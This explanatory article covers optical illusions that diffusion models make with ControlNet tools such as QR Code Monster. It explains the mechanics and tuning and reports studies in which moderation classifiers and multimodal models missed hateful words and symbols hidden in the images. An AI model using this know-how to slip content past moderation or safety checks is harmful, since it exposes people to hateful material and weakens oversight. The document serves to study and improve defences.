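# Optical illusions made with diffusion models as carriers of hidden content for multimodal AI

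## What is an image that hides a message in its structure?

A hidden-content illusion is an image of an ordinary scene that also forms a larger word, symbol or figure. The best-known example dates from September 2023, when Whiddington described it in *A New A.I.-Generation Technique Can Create Hypnotic Optical Art*. It shows seven people in evening dress walking down a brightly lit street. The scene looks ordinary until the viewer squints or shrinks the picture, which makes the dark clothes and the lighter gaps between them merge into the word "OBEY".

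Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, studied images whose second layer is hateful. They use the term surface scene for what the image appears to show at first glance, here the street. The hidden message is the word, symbol or figure that the large-scale structure forms. How hard the message is to see varies a good deal, but a person looking for it can spot it easily in most of the images they collected. Three annotators saw it straight away in 1,031 of the 1,571 images and needed a blurred or shrunken copy for the other 540. The annotators knew the list of possible messages, so a casual viewer would probably miss more.

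### The images of 2023

The technique grew out of decorative QR codes. In June 2023, a group called Monster Labs released an add-on for Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, that worked the squares of a QR code into an illustration. It relied on ControlNet, a method for using one picture to steer the generation of another, and users soon found that the steering picture did not have to be a QR code. In *Hidden Imagery In AI Art*, Walker traces hidden text to a Reddit tutorial of 17 July that used the words "New York" as its example.

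The results reached a wide audience in September. According to Know Your Meme, a Reddit user called Ugleh posted an image of a village whose buildings and shadows form a spiral on 10 September. A second village followed, laid out in squares, and TechSpot's *Trippy AI-generated geometric villages attract plenty of praise* reported that one post of it on X had almost 7 million views. The OBEY picture appeared on Reddit on 18 September. Its maker, a user called 3deal, presented it as a "subliminal advertisement".

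People kept using that label. Two days earlier, an X user called Cocktail Peanut had posted an anime-style scene with the McDonald's logo worked into it, along with a warning about humans who use AI to control other humans. Apolinário Passos, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Motherboard that the subliminal angle was "a bit sensationalist". He expected advertisers to use the trick openly, to make people look twice and talk about the picture.

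History supports his scepticism. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" at cinema audiences too fast for them to notice. According to Creative Bloq, the public was appalled, but it later emerged that he had lied about the results. Later experiments did find some effects under narrow conditions. In a 2005 Dutch study cited by Creative Bloq, subliminal messages made Lipton Ice more appealing to people who were already thirsty. Laptop Mag's *Could these Stable Diffusion AI illusions manipulate your mind with hidden messages?* describes a 2002 experiment in which viewers watched a *Simpsons* episode with 24 extra frames, half showing the word "Thirsty" and half showing a can of Coca-Cola. They rated themselves about 27% thirstier than before.

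Neither result bears much on the OBEY picture. Both experiments used material that appeared too briefly for anyone to notice, whereas a hidden-content illusion stays on the screen, and a person who has found the word can say what it is. The more serious problem is that automated checks often miss messages that people can read. By November 2023, there were already reports of users spreading hateful symbols this way.

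### Why squinting works

The effect depends on the difference between coarse and fine detail. Vision researchers measure this as spatial frequency, the number of times brightness swings from light to dark and back across a picture, in cycles per image. Four large letters across the width of a picture make about eight cycles, while buttons, hair and wet paving run to hundreds. In a hidden-content illusion, the low frequencies carry the message and the high frequencies carry most of what makes the surface scene convincing. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden structure in the subtler examples as faint, large-scale variation in brightness.

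A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. Squinting acts as one by blurring the image on the retina, and shrinking the picture does too, because each pixel of the small copy blends many pixels of the large one. Moving away from the picture instead puts more cycles into each degree of the viewer's visual field. Suppose the picture spans 10 degrees, roughly a fist at arm's length. Letters at 8 cycles per image are then at 0.8 cycles per degree, and texture at 200 cycles per image is at 20, which a good eye resolves easily. From four times as far away, the picture spans only 2.5 degrees. The texture is now at 80 cycles per degree, past the limit of about 60 for very sharp sight, so it disappears. The letters are at 3.2 cycles per degree, close to where human vision is most sensitive, so the word is easier to see.

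Images that hide a picture in their structure predate diffusion models. In the 1960s Leon Harmon, at Bell Laboratories, reduced a portrait of Abraham Lincoln to a small grid of uniform squares. In 1973 Scientific American printed a "Mona Lisa" made of 560 such squares and advised readers to squint at it or stand ten feet away. Scientific American's *Cracking the Da Vinci Code* explains the effect as masking. The brightness of the squares holds enough information to identify Lincoln even from close up, but the sharp edges between the squares make that information hard to see. Blurring the image reveals the face by removing those edges, without adding any information.

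Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, turned the same principle into a way of putting two pictures into one. Their formula is

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

where I₁ is the picture for the distant viewer, I₂ the picture for the near one, and G₁ and G₂ are low-pass filters that act on the spatial frequencies of each. The first term keeps the coarse part of I₁ and the second keeps the fine part of I₂. In one of their examples the coarse picture fades out around 16 cycles per image and the fine one comes in around 48; the gap between the two keeps them from muddying each other.

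Two of their observations carry over to the newer images. The first is that a viewer up close usually mistakes the coarse picture for shadow or noise. This works best where the edges of the two pictures coincide. In one hybrid, the back of a coarse elephant lies along the horizon of a landscape, so a viewer up close sees the line as part of the landscape. A generator that builds a whole scene around a word can align edges this way throughout the image. In the OBEY image, dark coats form the strokes of the letters, so the strokes don't look out of place.

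Which picture people see in a hybrid also depends on how long they look. In experiments Schyns and Oliva published in 1994, people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, and people who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. They did not notice that there were two pictures. So people perceive coarse structure very early, then stop noticing it as they perceive the detail.

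### The arithmetic of averaging

To see how much blurring can do, suppose a letter is 20 levels lighter than its surroundings on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the whole image is covered in texture that varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 40 levels. For a single pixel, the letter then differs from the background by half a standard deviation (20/40). If the texture follows a bell curve, someone guessing from one pixel whether it belonged to the letter would be right about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

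Now average the pixels in blocks of 8 by 8, or 64 at a time. The letter is still 20 levels lighter, because averaging leaves a constant difference alone. The texture partly cancels itself out. If the 64 values are independent, their average varies with a standard deviation of

40 / √64 = 5

and the letter stands 20/5, or four, standard deviations clear of its background. The same guess is now right about 98% of the time. The block size is a realistic one. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, work with a reduced view, a scaled-down copy that brings out coarse structure, at one eighth of the original width and height. Each of its pixels stands for 64 of the original's.

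Averaging removes less of the texture in a real photograph, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. If they come in clumps of four, a block of 64 holds only 16 independent values. The texture's standard deviation then falls to 10 levels instead of 5, and the letter stands out by two standard deviations. But once the blocks are wider than the letter's strokes, each one mixes letter and background, and the 20-level difference begins to shrink. The right amount of blur therefore depends on the size of the message, which someone searching for an unknown message cannot know in advance.

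People find the hidden message by trying different ways of looking at the image. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, asked ten participants to name characters hidden in generated scenes and in patterned noise, with no time limit. The participants got 99% or more right, and all of them squinted or moved back without being told to. When each image was shown for only a second, the same participants got 60% right. The near-perfect score is partly due to selection, because Tu and colleagues had already discarded the images in which the generator had destroyed the character. The drop to 60% still suggests that people need time to squint or move back before they can read these images.

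Pictures from real use give a similar result. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 images, most of them profile photos, from a working moderation system. Six people transcribed them and scored 98.6 on ANLS, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a transcription matches the true text, with partial credit for near misses. The true text also came from human annotators, so the score mostly shows that people agree about what such images contain.

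### The machines that look at images

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal. A user can upload a photograph and ask the model what it shows or to transcribe any text in it.

The language model receives an image as numerical features, which a separate network called a vision encoder computes from the pixels. The most common type of encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and computes each patch's features using information from the other patches.

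The language model receives a sequence of visual tokens, each a feature vector representing one small region of the image. The open model that Peng and colleagues studied most closely used a median of 400 tokens per image for the images they collected. A stroke of a hidden letter may cross dozens of these regions without being the main subject of any.

A moderation classifier labels an image as acceptable or not, without a written prompt, and often sorts problems into categories such as hate, violence or sexual content. Google's SafeSearch is one example, and Stable Diffusion comes with another that screens the model's output. Moderation classifiers and multimodal models overlap in practice, because a platform can also ask a multimodal model whether an image contains anything hateful.

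### Three readers

There are other ways to put content into an image, and people tend to conflate them when discussing hidden messages. The quickest way to distinguish them is by who can read the content. In a system that screens uploads before an AI assistant answers, the possible readers are a person who sees the image, the check that screens it, and the model that uses it after the check. A machine "reads" the content if it reports it or responds to it.

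| Method | A person | The check | The model behind the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text pasted on a picture | Yes | Often, though some classifiers miss it | Usually |
| Data stored in pixel values | No | Only with a matching decoder | Only with a matching decoder |
| Tiny optimised perturbation | No | Responds if it resembles the attacker's target | Responds if it resembles the attacker's target |
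| Hidden-content illusion | Yes, often after squinting or stepping back | Usually not | Usually not, from the image as uploaded |

Models differ even in how well they detect hateful text that is visible. Qu and colleagues tested 23 images that showed a slur or hateful phrase in plain type, without an illusion. Google's multimodal model Gemini 2 flagged 87% of them, while SafeSearch flagged none. A classifier that has learned to recognize hateful pictures may not use the words in them.

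The classic form of steganography stores a message as data in pixel values, not as a picture. The sender changes brightness values by about one level so that the pattern of odd and even numbers encodes the data, which a recipient can read with the right software. Everyone else sees an ordinary photograph. Shrinking the image usually destroys the data, whereas a hidden-content illusion survives shrinking very well.

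An optimised perturbation is a faint pattern of pixel changes that an algorithm adjusts until a neural network's output changes. A person cannot read a message in it, close up or far away. It works on the network that the attacker tuned it against and sometimes on similar networks.

The illusions reverse this last case, because a person can read the message but machines mostly miss it. Peng and colleagues show examples in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models each answered that an image contained no text, although a person could read the string.

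The person, the check and the model behind it may therefore differ in whether they detect the hidden content, so evidence about one does not settle the matter for another. Which of them matters depends on the threat. A hateful symbol does its harm when people can recognize it and the check misses it, regardless of whether any other model detects it. A message meant to get past a check and reach an AI model works only if the check misses it and the model detects it, whether or not a person can. This second combination is harder to achieve than it sounds. Qu and colleagues found that two open classifiers in their tests, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, use the same type of vision encoder as several of the open multimodal models, so if a classifier misses the hidden content, the model may well miss it too.

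## How does a diffusion model build a scene around a hidden shape?

Qu et al. and Peng et al. both made their test images with Stable Diffusion and a ControlNet. Stable Diffusion generates a scene from a text prompt, and the ControlNet keeps the scene's light and dark areas close to those of a control image, which is a plain picture of the message. The control image influences the scene from the first step of generation, so the scene's own objects form the message.

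### Compressing the picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it generates a compressed version of an image and then expands it into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people cannot perceive, but a model that works on pixels has to process all of it. Training the strongest pixel-based models of the time often took hundreds of GPU-days.

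Two extra networks handle the compression. An encoder E turns an image x into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z = E(x), and a decoder turns a latent back into an image that looks almost the same as the original. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. The latent has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the picture's 786,432.

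Each position in the latent grid represents a square of 8 by 8 pixels, and the grid keeps the picture's layout, so a letter that fills the picture also fills the grid. A twig three pixels wide is narrower than one position, and the decoder has to draw it from the few numbers stored there and nearby.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The generator learns from real pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. They take the latent z₀ of a picture and mix it with noise:

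zₜ = aₜ z₀ + bₜ ε

Here ε is a grid of the same size filled with independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and t is the noise level. The weights aₜ and bₜ follow a fixed schedule. As t rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows, until the latent is almost pure noise.

A network then receives the noisy latent zₜ, the noise level t and the picture's caption p, and estimates the noise. If ε̂ stands for that estimate, training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

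L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, p)‖² ]

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the true and the estimated noise over the whole grid. E is the average over many pictures, noise levels and random draws.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture. Rearranging the noising equation gives

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − bₜ ε̂) / aₜ

where ẑ₀ is the clean latent that the network's estimate implies. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it and repeats this many times. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

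The prompt steers this process through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At each position of the grid, the network computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q comes from the image features, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. Each position thus receives its own mixture of the words, and "snow" can matter more in one part of the picture than in another.

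Most systems strengthen the prompt further with classifier-free guidance, or text guidance for short. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the software combines the results:

ε* = ε̂(∅) + γ [ε̂(p) − ε̂(∅)]

The difference in brackets is the effect of the prompt, and the text guidance scale γ exaggerates it. This gives a user much control over what appears in a picture but little over where it appears.

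### How ControlNet adds a second picture

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets users specify the layout of a generated picture with another image. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala trained versions for outlines, depth maps, human poses and rough sketches, among others. The largest datasets for such tasks held about 100,000 images, some 50,000 times fewer than the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, so retraining the whole generator on them could make it lose much of what it had learned.

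ControlNet freezes Stable Diffusion and trains a copy of part of its noise-estimating network. That network has a series of blocks that shrink the grid from 64 by 64 positions to 8 by 8, a middle block, and a series of blocks that enlarge the grid again. Shortcuts carry features from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. ControlNet copies the 12 shrinking blocks and the middle block. A small separate network first converts the control image into a 64 by 64 grid of features for the copy. ControlNet then adds the copy's output to the frozen network's shortcuts and middle block.

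For a single block, the combined output is

y′ = F(x; Θ) + Z( F( x + Z(c; Θ₁); Θ′ ); Θ₂ )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the set of features entering the block, and c is the set of features from the control image.
- F(x; Θ) is the output of the frozen block, whose parameters Θ never change.
- Θ′ is the copy's own set of parameters, which starts out identical to Θ and changes during training.
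- Z is a zero convolution, a layer that multiplies the features at each position by a table of weights and adds a constant. All these numbers start at zero. Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the parameters of the two zero convolutions.

The inner zero convolution feeds the control image into the copy, and the outer one feeds the copy's output into the frozen network. Before training, both output zero, so y′ equals F(x; Θ). A newly attached ControlNet therefore does not change Stable Diffusion's pictures, and the untrained layers add no random noise that would damage the copy.

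A layer of zeros can still learn, as a one-number version shows. The outer layer computes w·h + b, where h is the copy's output and both w and b start at zero. The effect of a small change in w is proportional to h, which is not zero because the copy already works as well as the original. The first training step can therefore move w away from zero. The copy and the inner layer don't change in that step, because any correction to them is multiplied by w, which is still zero. They start learning in the next step.

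Zhang and colleagues tested whether starting these layers at zero mattered by starting them with random numbers instead. Performance fell to about the level of a much smaller add-on that replaced each copied block with a single layer. The small add-on could not interpret the control image when the prompt was vague or missing, but the full ControlNet could. During training, they had replaced half of the prompts with empty text, so the network had to learn to interpret control images without a prompt.

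*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a ControlNet produces good pictures throughout training but ignores the control image at first, then abruptly starts to follow it, usually within 10,000 training steps. *Text2Thermal* (2026), which uses a ControlNet to generate thermal images, describes the ControlNet's influence as growing gradually. Both descriptions can be right if the weights grow a little at each step but the layout changes visibly only once they are large enough.

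Training a ControlNet takes little computing power. Zhang and colleagues trained one for depth maps in five days on a single consumer graphics card. They compared it with an industrial model trained on more than 12 million pictures over thousands of GPU hours. Twelve people tried to tell the two models' images apart, and their precision was 52%, close to chance. The modest hardware requirement helps explain how a small group like Monster Labs could release its own ControlNet. A finished ControlNet also works with the many variants of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists have adapted to particular styles, so the same hidden word can appear in a photorealistic street or an anime scene.

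### A letter in the snow

Suppose the control image shows a black letter L on a white background, with strokes 64 pixels wide, and the prompt describes a snowy field at the edge of a wood. The strokes are 8 positions wide in the latent. As the ControlNet's copied blocks shrink the grid, the strokes narrow to 4, 2 and finally 1 position, so the letter is still present at every resolution where the ControlNet acts.

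Generation starts from random noise. At the first steps, the estimated picture ẑ₀ is a pale blur with a dark band down the left side and another along the bottom. Without the control image, the prompt and chance patterns in the starting noise would determine where the dark areas go. The ControlNet contributes at every step, but after a while the dark bands are also part of the latent, and each new estimate builds on them.

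The frozen network still pushes the latent towards pictures like those it was trained on. In a snowy field, the dark upright of an L might become a fir tree and its base a stone wall. The last steps fill in bark, needles and snow between the stones. Branches stick out past the edge of the upright, and patches of snow break up the wall. These details soften the outline of the L but hardly change the average brightness over a large area, so the letter remains visible when the viewer squints.

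The coarse layout settles first because it is all that the network can estimate under heavy noise. Suppose that dark and pale areas of the latent differ by 1 unit, and that the noise at an early step has a standard deviation of 5. At a single position the difference is only a fifth of a standard deviation, so any detail of that size is lost. The upright stroke of the L, however, covers about 8 by 40 positions. Averaged over all 320, the noise has a standard deviation of

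5 / √320 ≈ 0.28

and the stroke stands out by more than three and a half standard deviations.

Real pictures also have most of their variation at coarse scales. In the moderation images that Peng and colleagues collected, patterns that repeat no more often than every 32 pixels account for 91.3% of the variation, while those that repeat more often than every 8 pixels account for 0.5%. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, with less than half a percent in the coarse band and roughly 95% in the fine one. Relative to the noise, the coarse structure of these images is therefore tens of thousands of times stronger than the fine detail. These figures apply only roughly to Stable Diffusion, because they describe pixels and the model adds its noise to the latent. But the latent preserves the layout of the picture, so the order should be the same, coarse before fine.

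The early estimates are blurred because the network is trained to minimize squared error. When a detail could take many values, the estimate with the smallest expected error is their average, and averaging many sharp pictures gives a blurry one. The network has enough information to produce a particular branch or stone only after most of the noise is gone.

### QR Code Monster

A ControlNet trained on outlines would tend to turn the L into an object with that outline, such as a wooden letter standing in the snow. Hiding the letter requires a network that follows areas of light and dark without reproducing their edges exactly. Decorative QR codes require a similar network. A scanner reads each square of the code as dark or light, and the code contains enough redundant data to correct some errors. The picture inside the squares can vary as long as their brightness is roughly right.

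Monster Labs' *control_v1p_sd15_qrcode_monster* (2023), usually known as QR Code Monster, is the ControlNet used to make the images of 2023. The group uploaded a second version in July. It describes a later edition, *Controlnet QR Code Monster v1 For SDXL*, as a tool for making creative QR codes that still scan, and adds that illusions "should also work well". The examples include a corridor, a fruit salad and a landscape with a checkerboard worked into it.

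Researchers have since used the same tool to make test images. Peng and colleagues drew strings of characters as black-and-white control images and used the second version of QR Code Monster to work them into varied scenes. The control images showed them exactly where every stroke lay, which they could not know for the pictures from a real moderation system. They could also change one thing at a time.

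One experiment used 500 pairs of images, each with one image containing hidden text and one without. For the images without text, the ControlNet stayed on but was given a plain black picture. When it was left off for those images instead, a simple classifier separated the two groups slightly better. The ControlNet evidently leaves traces in an image apart from the message, and a test that ignores them will overstate how well a model detects hidden text.

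### Too weak, too strong

Conditioning strength is the weight that the generator gives to the control image. In the equation for a ControlNet block, it is a number s that multiplies the copy's contribution:

y′ = F(x; Θ) + s · Z( F( x + Z(c; Θ₁); Θ′ ); Θ₂ )

When s is zero, the control image has no effect and Stable Diffusion produces an ordinary snowy field. As s grows, the strokes of the L become darker and more uniform, and fewer branches and patches of snow interrupt them. When s is large enough, the picture looks like a letter with a snow texture.

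The letter in the earlier example was 20 brightness levels lighter than its textured background. If a weaker setting cuts the difference to 5 levels, averaging blocks of 64 pixels still reduces the texture's standard deviation from 40 levels to 5, but the letter stands out by only one standard deviation. A guess about whether one block belongs to the letter is then right about 69% of the time. If a stronger setting raises the difference to 80 levels, the letter stands out by two standard deviations at every pixel, and viewers can see it without squinting.

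Qu and colleagues observed this trade-off in generated images. As they raised the conditioning strength, their annotators found the message in a growing share of the pictures. Past a certain point, though, the annotators saw the message at once in more of the pictures.

Peng and colleagues varied the strength over the same 200 scenes and measured how accurately an open model read the text before and after they trained it to read hidden text. At a weak setting that largely destroyed the strokes, accuracy was 0.597 before training and 0.615 after, a gap that could be due to chance. At a stronger setting, training clearly improved accuracy, from 0.886 to 0.944, and at a still higher one both versions read nearly everything. Training helped only where enough of the strokes remained, which suggests that a weak setting removes the message from the image rather than just making it harder to notice.

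The right strength varies from picture to picture. According to Monster Labs, the result depends heavily on the prompt, since a code blends easily into some scenes but needs careful adjustment in others. A wood in winter has many dark and light objects that can form the strokes, while a clear sky has almost none. The size of the message and the starting noise also affect the result, so users commonly generate several versions and keep the best.

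Designers of decorative QR codes face a stricter version of the same compromise, because a phone either scans the code or doesn't. *Text2QR* (2024) addresses this by preparing a better control image. The user first generates a picture they like. The system then blends it with the QR code into a blueprint, which serves as the ControlNet's control image and already contains much of the intended scene.

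### Two settings with one name

The literature on these images uses "guidance scale" for two things. Qu and colleagues use it for the conditioning strength s, as do the instructions for QR Code Monster. In most other work on diffusion models, it refers to the text guidance scale γ. The QR Code Monster tutorial from OpenVINO, a toolkit for running neural networks, gives each its own parameter. In the snowy field, raising γ makes the picture match the description of the scene more closely, while raising s makes the L more visible.

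The two settings can still affect each other. Text guidance exaggerates the difference between an estimate with the prompt and one without it. If the control image goes into both estimates, as in OpenVINO's version, the guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt. If it goes only into the estimate with the prompt, γ exaggerates the control image's effect too. Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they generated pictures without any prompt. The guidance had no effect when the control image was in both estimates, because the two estimates were identical, and it was too strong when the control image was in only one. They chose to put the control image in only one estimate and weakened the ControlNet's connections by different amounts at different resolutions.

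### Pictures that change when turned

Diffusion models can also produce double images without a ControlNet, though most of these do not hide a message. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, made pictures that show one subject as they stand and another after a transformation such as a rotation. They gave the model one prompt for each view and averaged its noise estimates:

ε̃ = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ⁻¹( ε̂( vᵢ(xₜ), t, pᵢ ) )

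N is the number of views, xₜ is the noisy picture, vᵢ is the transformation that produces view i, and pᵢ is the prompt for that view. For a picture that shows a different subject when turned upside down, the model estimates the noise in the upright picture with one prompt and in the inverted picture with the other. The software turns the second estimate the right way up and averages the two. Removing this average from the picture moves it towards both subjects at once.

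The method works only if the noise in the transformed picture has the same distribution as the noise the model learned to remove. Geng and colleagues showed that this requires an orthogonal transformation, one that preserves lengths and angles when the pixel values are treated as a single long vector. Any rearrangement of the pixels qualifies, including rotating the picture, mirroring it, or cutting it into jigsaw pieces that fit together in two ways. So does reversing the colours.

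Visual Anagrams cannot use a blurred version of the picture, like the one a squinting viewer sees, as one of its views, because blurring weakens the noise and permanently removes detail. Each picture it makes contains two scenes in the same pixels, and neither scene is the coarse structure of the other. Both scenes also come from text prompts, so a user has no direct way to supply the exact shape of a word or symbol.

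Geng and colleagues used a model that generates pixels directly, because moving a position in a latent grid moves a block of pixels without turning its contents. With latents, straight lines came out as rows of short slanted strokes. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) reports that the views also pull the picture towards different structures and meanings, which can leave the two subjects awkwardly fused, and that this problem is worse in latent models that use only a few steps.

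*Diffusion Illusions* (2023), by Burgert and colleagues, produces similar illusions more slowly. It starts with an image and adjusts it repeatedly, using a diffusion model to measure how well each transformed view matches its prompt. This technique, called score distillation, can in principle handle every transformation that Visual Anagrams can, and others, but Geng and colleagues found the results noticeably worse. They used CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, to score each image by its less successful view. At the 95th percentile on their own set of prompts, Visual Anagrams scored 0.326 and Burgert and colleagues' method scored 0.283. Burgert and colleagues also made physical versions of their illusions. Despite the paper's subtitle, *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, most of its illusions are also pictures with two or more subjects, and a viewer who applies the right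 transformation sees the second one plainly.

### Separate prompts for coarse and fine detail

*Factorized Diffusion* (2024) comes closest to the images made with ControlNet. It splits a picture into components, such as coarse and fine detail, and gives each its own prompt. At every step the model estimates the noise once per prompt, and the software takes the matching component from each estimate. With two components, the combined estimate is

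ε̃ = low( ε̂(xₜ, t, p₁) ) + high( ε̂(xₜ, t, p₂) )

where "low" keeps the coarse part of an estimate and "high" keeps the fine part. The result is a hybrid image that shows the subject of p₂ from nearby and that of p₁ from a distance.

Oliva and colleagues' formula for hybrid images has the same form, but it combines two finished pictures, and someone has to choose a pair whose edges line up. In *Factorized Diffusion* both subjects develop together, and each estimate starts from the combined noisy picture, so the fine detail can adapt to the coarse shapes as they appear. Splitting the picture into three bands gives triple hybrids, which change twice as the viewer moves away. Splitting it by colour gives pictures that show one subject in grey and another in colour.

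Most of these hybrids show two or three scenes and hide no message. The method can make hidden-content illusions by using a word or symbol as the coarse component, because it can build hybrids from existing pictures as well as from text. A ControlNet does this more directly, since the control image can be any shape and the conditioning strength adjusts how visible that shape is.

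## Do moderation systems catch hidden hateful content?

Less than two months after the OBEY picture appeared, users of the message board 4chan were hiding Nazi symbols, an antisemitic caricature and far-right slogans in harmless-looking AI-generated pictures. Cauberghs (2023) described the practice in *For the Lulz?*, written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network. The same users had already been mass-producing openly hateful cartoons with AI image generators, and one of them had posted detailed instructions so that others could join in. Cauberghs saw the hidden images partly as an inside joke for people who knew what to look for. He also expected them to make moderation harder, because software would have to tell a deliberate figure from a chance resemblance, which people also find difficult.

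The images soon spread beyond 4chan. In *Propaganda for Fun*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, collected examples from Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. Some hid symbols, and others hid calls for deportation or violence. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which showed a mountain range that appears to contain a portrait of Hitler. The company that sold the space apologised and said the messages were "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". ADL does not say whether those filters were people or software.

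Both articles show that people use the technique and that some of the images stay online long enough for a researcher to find them. Neither estimates how many such images circulated or how many the platforms removed, and collections of examples can't show how often moderation fails.

By 2026 advertisers were also using the same trick. The images that Peng and colleagues took from a working moderation system hide web domains, contact details and slogans. Nearly all combine Chinese characters with Latin letters, averaging about four of each. The model that reviewed such images reported no text. The collection contains only images with hidden text of this kind, and Peng and colleagues do not report how many similar images the system caught.

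In nearly all of these cases, the poster wants people to read the message and a machine to miss it. A web address in a profile photo earns nothing unless someone types it in, so the poster can't make it too faint to read. People who can read a message can also report it, which gives platforms one defence that does not depend on software. That defence is weakest where the audience sympathises with the message, and ADL found accounts and channels devoted entirely to making hateful AI images.

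### 1,860 test images

Qu and colleagues measured how often automated checks fail. They needed images whose hidden messages they already knew, so they made their own.

To collect the messages, the researchers first had a language model list common slurs and notorious hate symbols. They added five phrases from earlier work and searched the web for two or three pictures of each symbol. This gave them 25 pieces of text and 45 pictures, each as a plain control image. They then asked GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, whether each image contained hateful or sensitive content, and dropped the eight it classified as harmless. That left 23 pieces of hate speech and 39 pictures of 18 symbols, for a total of 62 messages.

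GPT-4o generated a list of 30 surface scenes, such as a forest or a desert, and a detailed prompt for each came from a public gallery of AI images. Combining each of the 62 messages with each scene gave 1,860 images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker was off during generation so that it would not block any of them.

The three annotators, all members of the research team, then sorted the images by majority vote. They looked first at the originals, then at blurred or shrunken copies of those in which they had found nothing. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.783, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure corrects for agreement expected by chance.

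| Message type | Images made | Message plain | Message faint | No legible message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 690 | 248 | 356 | 86 |
| Hate symbols | 1,170 | 783 | 184 | 203 |
| Total | 1,860 | 1,031 | 540 | 289 |

The message survived in 1,571 images, or 84.5%. Qu and colleagues got this rate without adjusting individual pictures, and someone who made several versions and kept the best would get a higher rate. In discussing misuse, ADL similarly notes that making these images takes little time and almost no artistic skill.

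Among the images that carried a message, the message was faint in 59% of those with written hate speech and 19% of those with symbols. Qu and colleagues used a higher conditioning strength for the symbols, so this difference doesn't show that words are easier to hide.

### What the checks flagged

Qu and colleagues ran the 1,571 images through six moderation classifiers. Four are commercial services: OpenAI's Omni, Google's SafeSearch, and Microsoft's Image Moderation API and Multimodal Moderation API. The other two are open: Q16, which researchers have used to find unsafe pictures in large training datasets, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

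The scoring favoured the classifiers. Where a service returned a likelihood label for hate, "possible" or higher counted as a hit. For Omni, Q16 and the safety checker, flagging an image as unsafe for any reason counted as a hit.

Qu and colleagues asked nine multimodal models whether the image contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content. They used three increasingly explicit versions of the question: one that did not mention hidden content, one with an instruction to inspect the image for hidden patterns, and one with a statement that the image was an optical illusion. The scores are averages over the three versions.

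A fourth prompt gave the models the steps that help people see the hidden content: blur the image, shrink it, raise the contrast, look for a pattern, then decide. The models still received only the original image, so they could only describe the first three steps without carrying them out.

The table shows the share of images that each system flagged. The last column covers illusions that hide a harmless digit. Figures for the multimodal models come from the three direct questions, except LLaVA-Next's results for hidden speech and hidden symbols, which come from the step-by-step prompt, where it did best.

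| System | Undisguised speech | Undisguised symbols | Hidden speech | Hidden symbols | Hidden digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2% |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation API | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Microsoft Image Moderation API | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
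| OpenAI Omni | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4V | 82.6% | 53.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9% | 82.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7% | 43.6% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 9% |

Q16, the best of the classifiers, missed more than three quarters of the hidden messages. The four commercial services each flagged less than 2% of the hidden hate speech and less than 2% of the hidden hate symbols. LLaVA-Next scored highest among the multimodal models, with 10.2% for speech and 9.0% for symbols. Qu and colleagues reported the failures to the platforms concerned.

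How much the illusion contributes to the low detection rates depends on the system. Omni caught only one of the 23 undisguised texts and one of the 39 undisguised symbols, and SafeSearch and Microsoft's Image Moderation API caught none of the undisguised speech. These three systems would therefore score low on the same messages even without the illusion.

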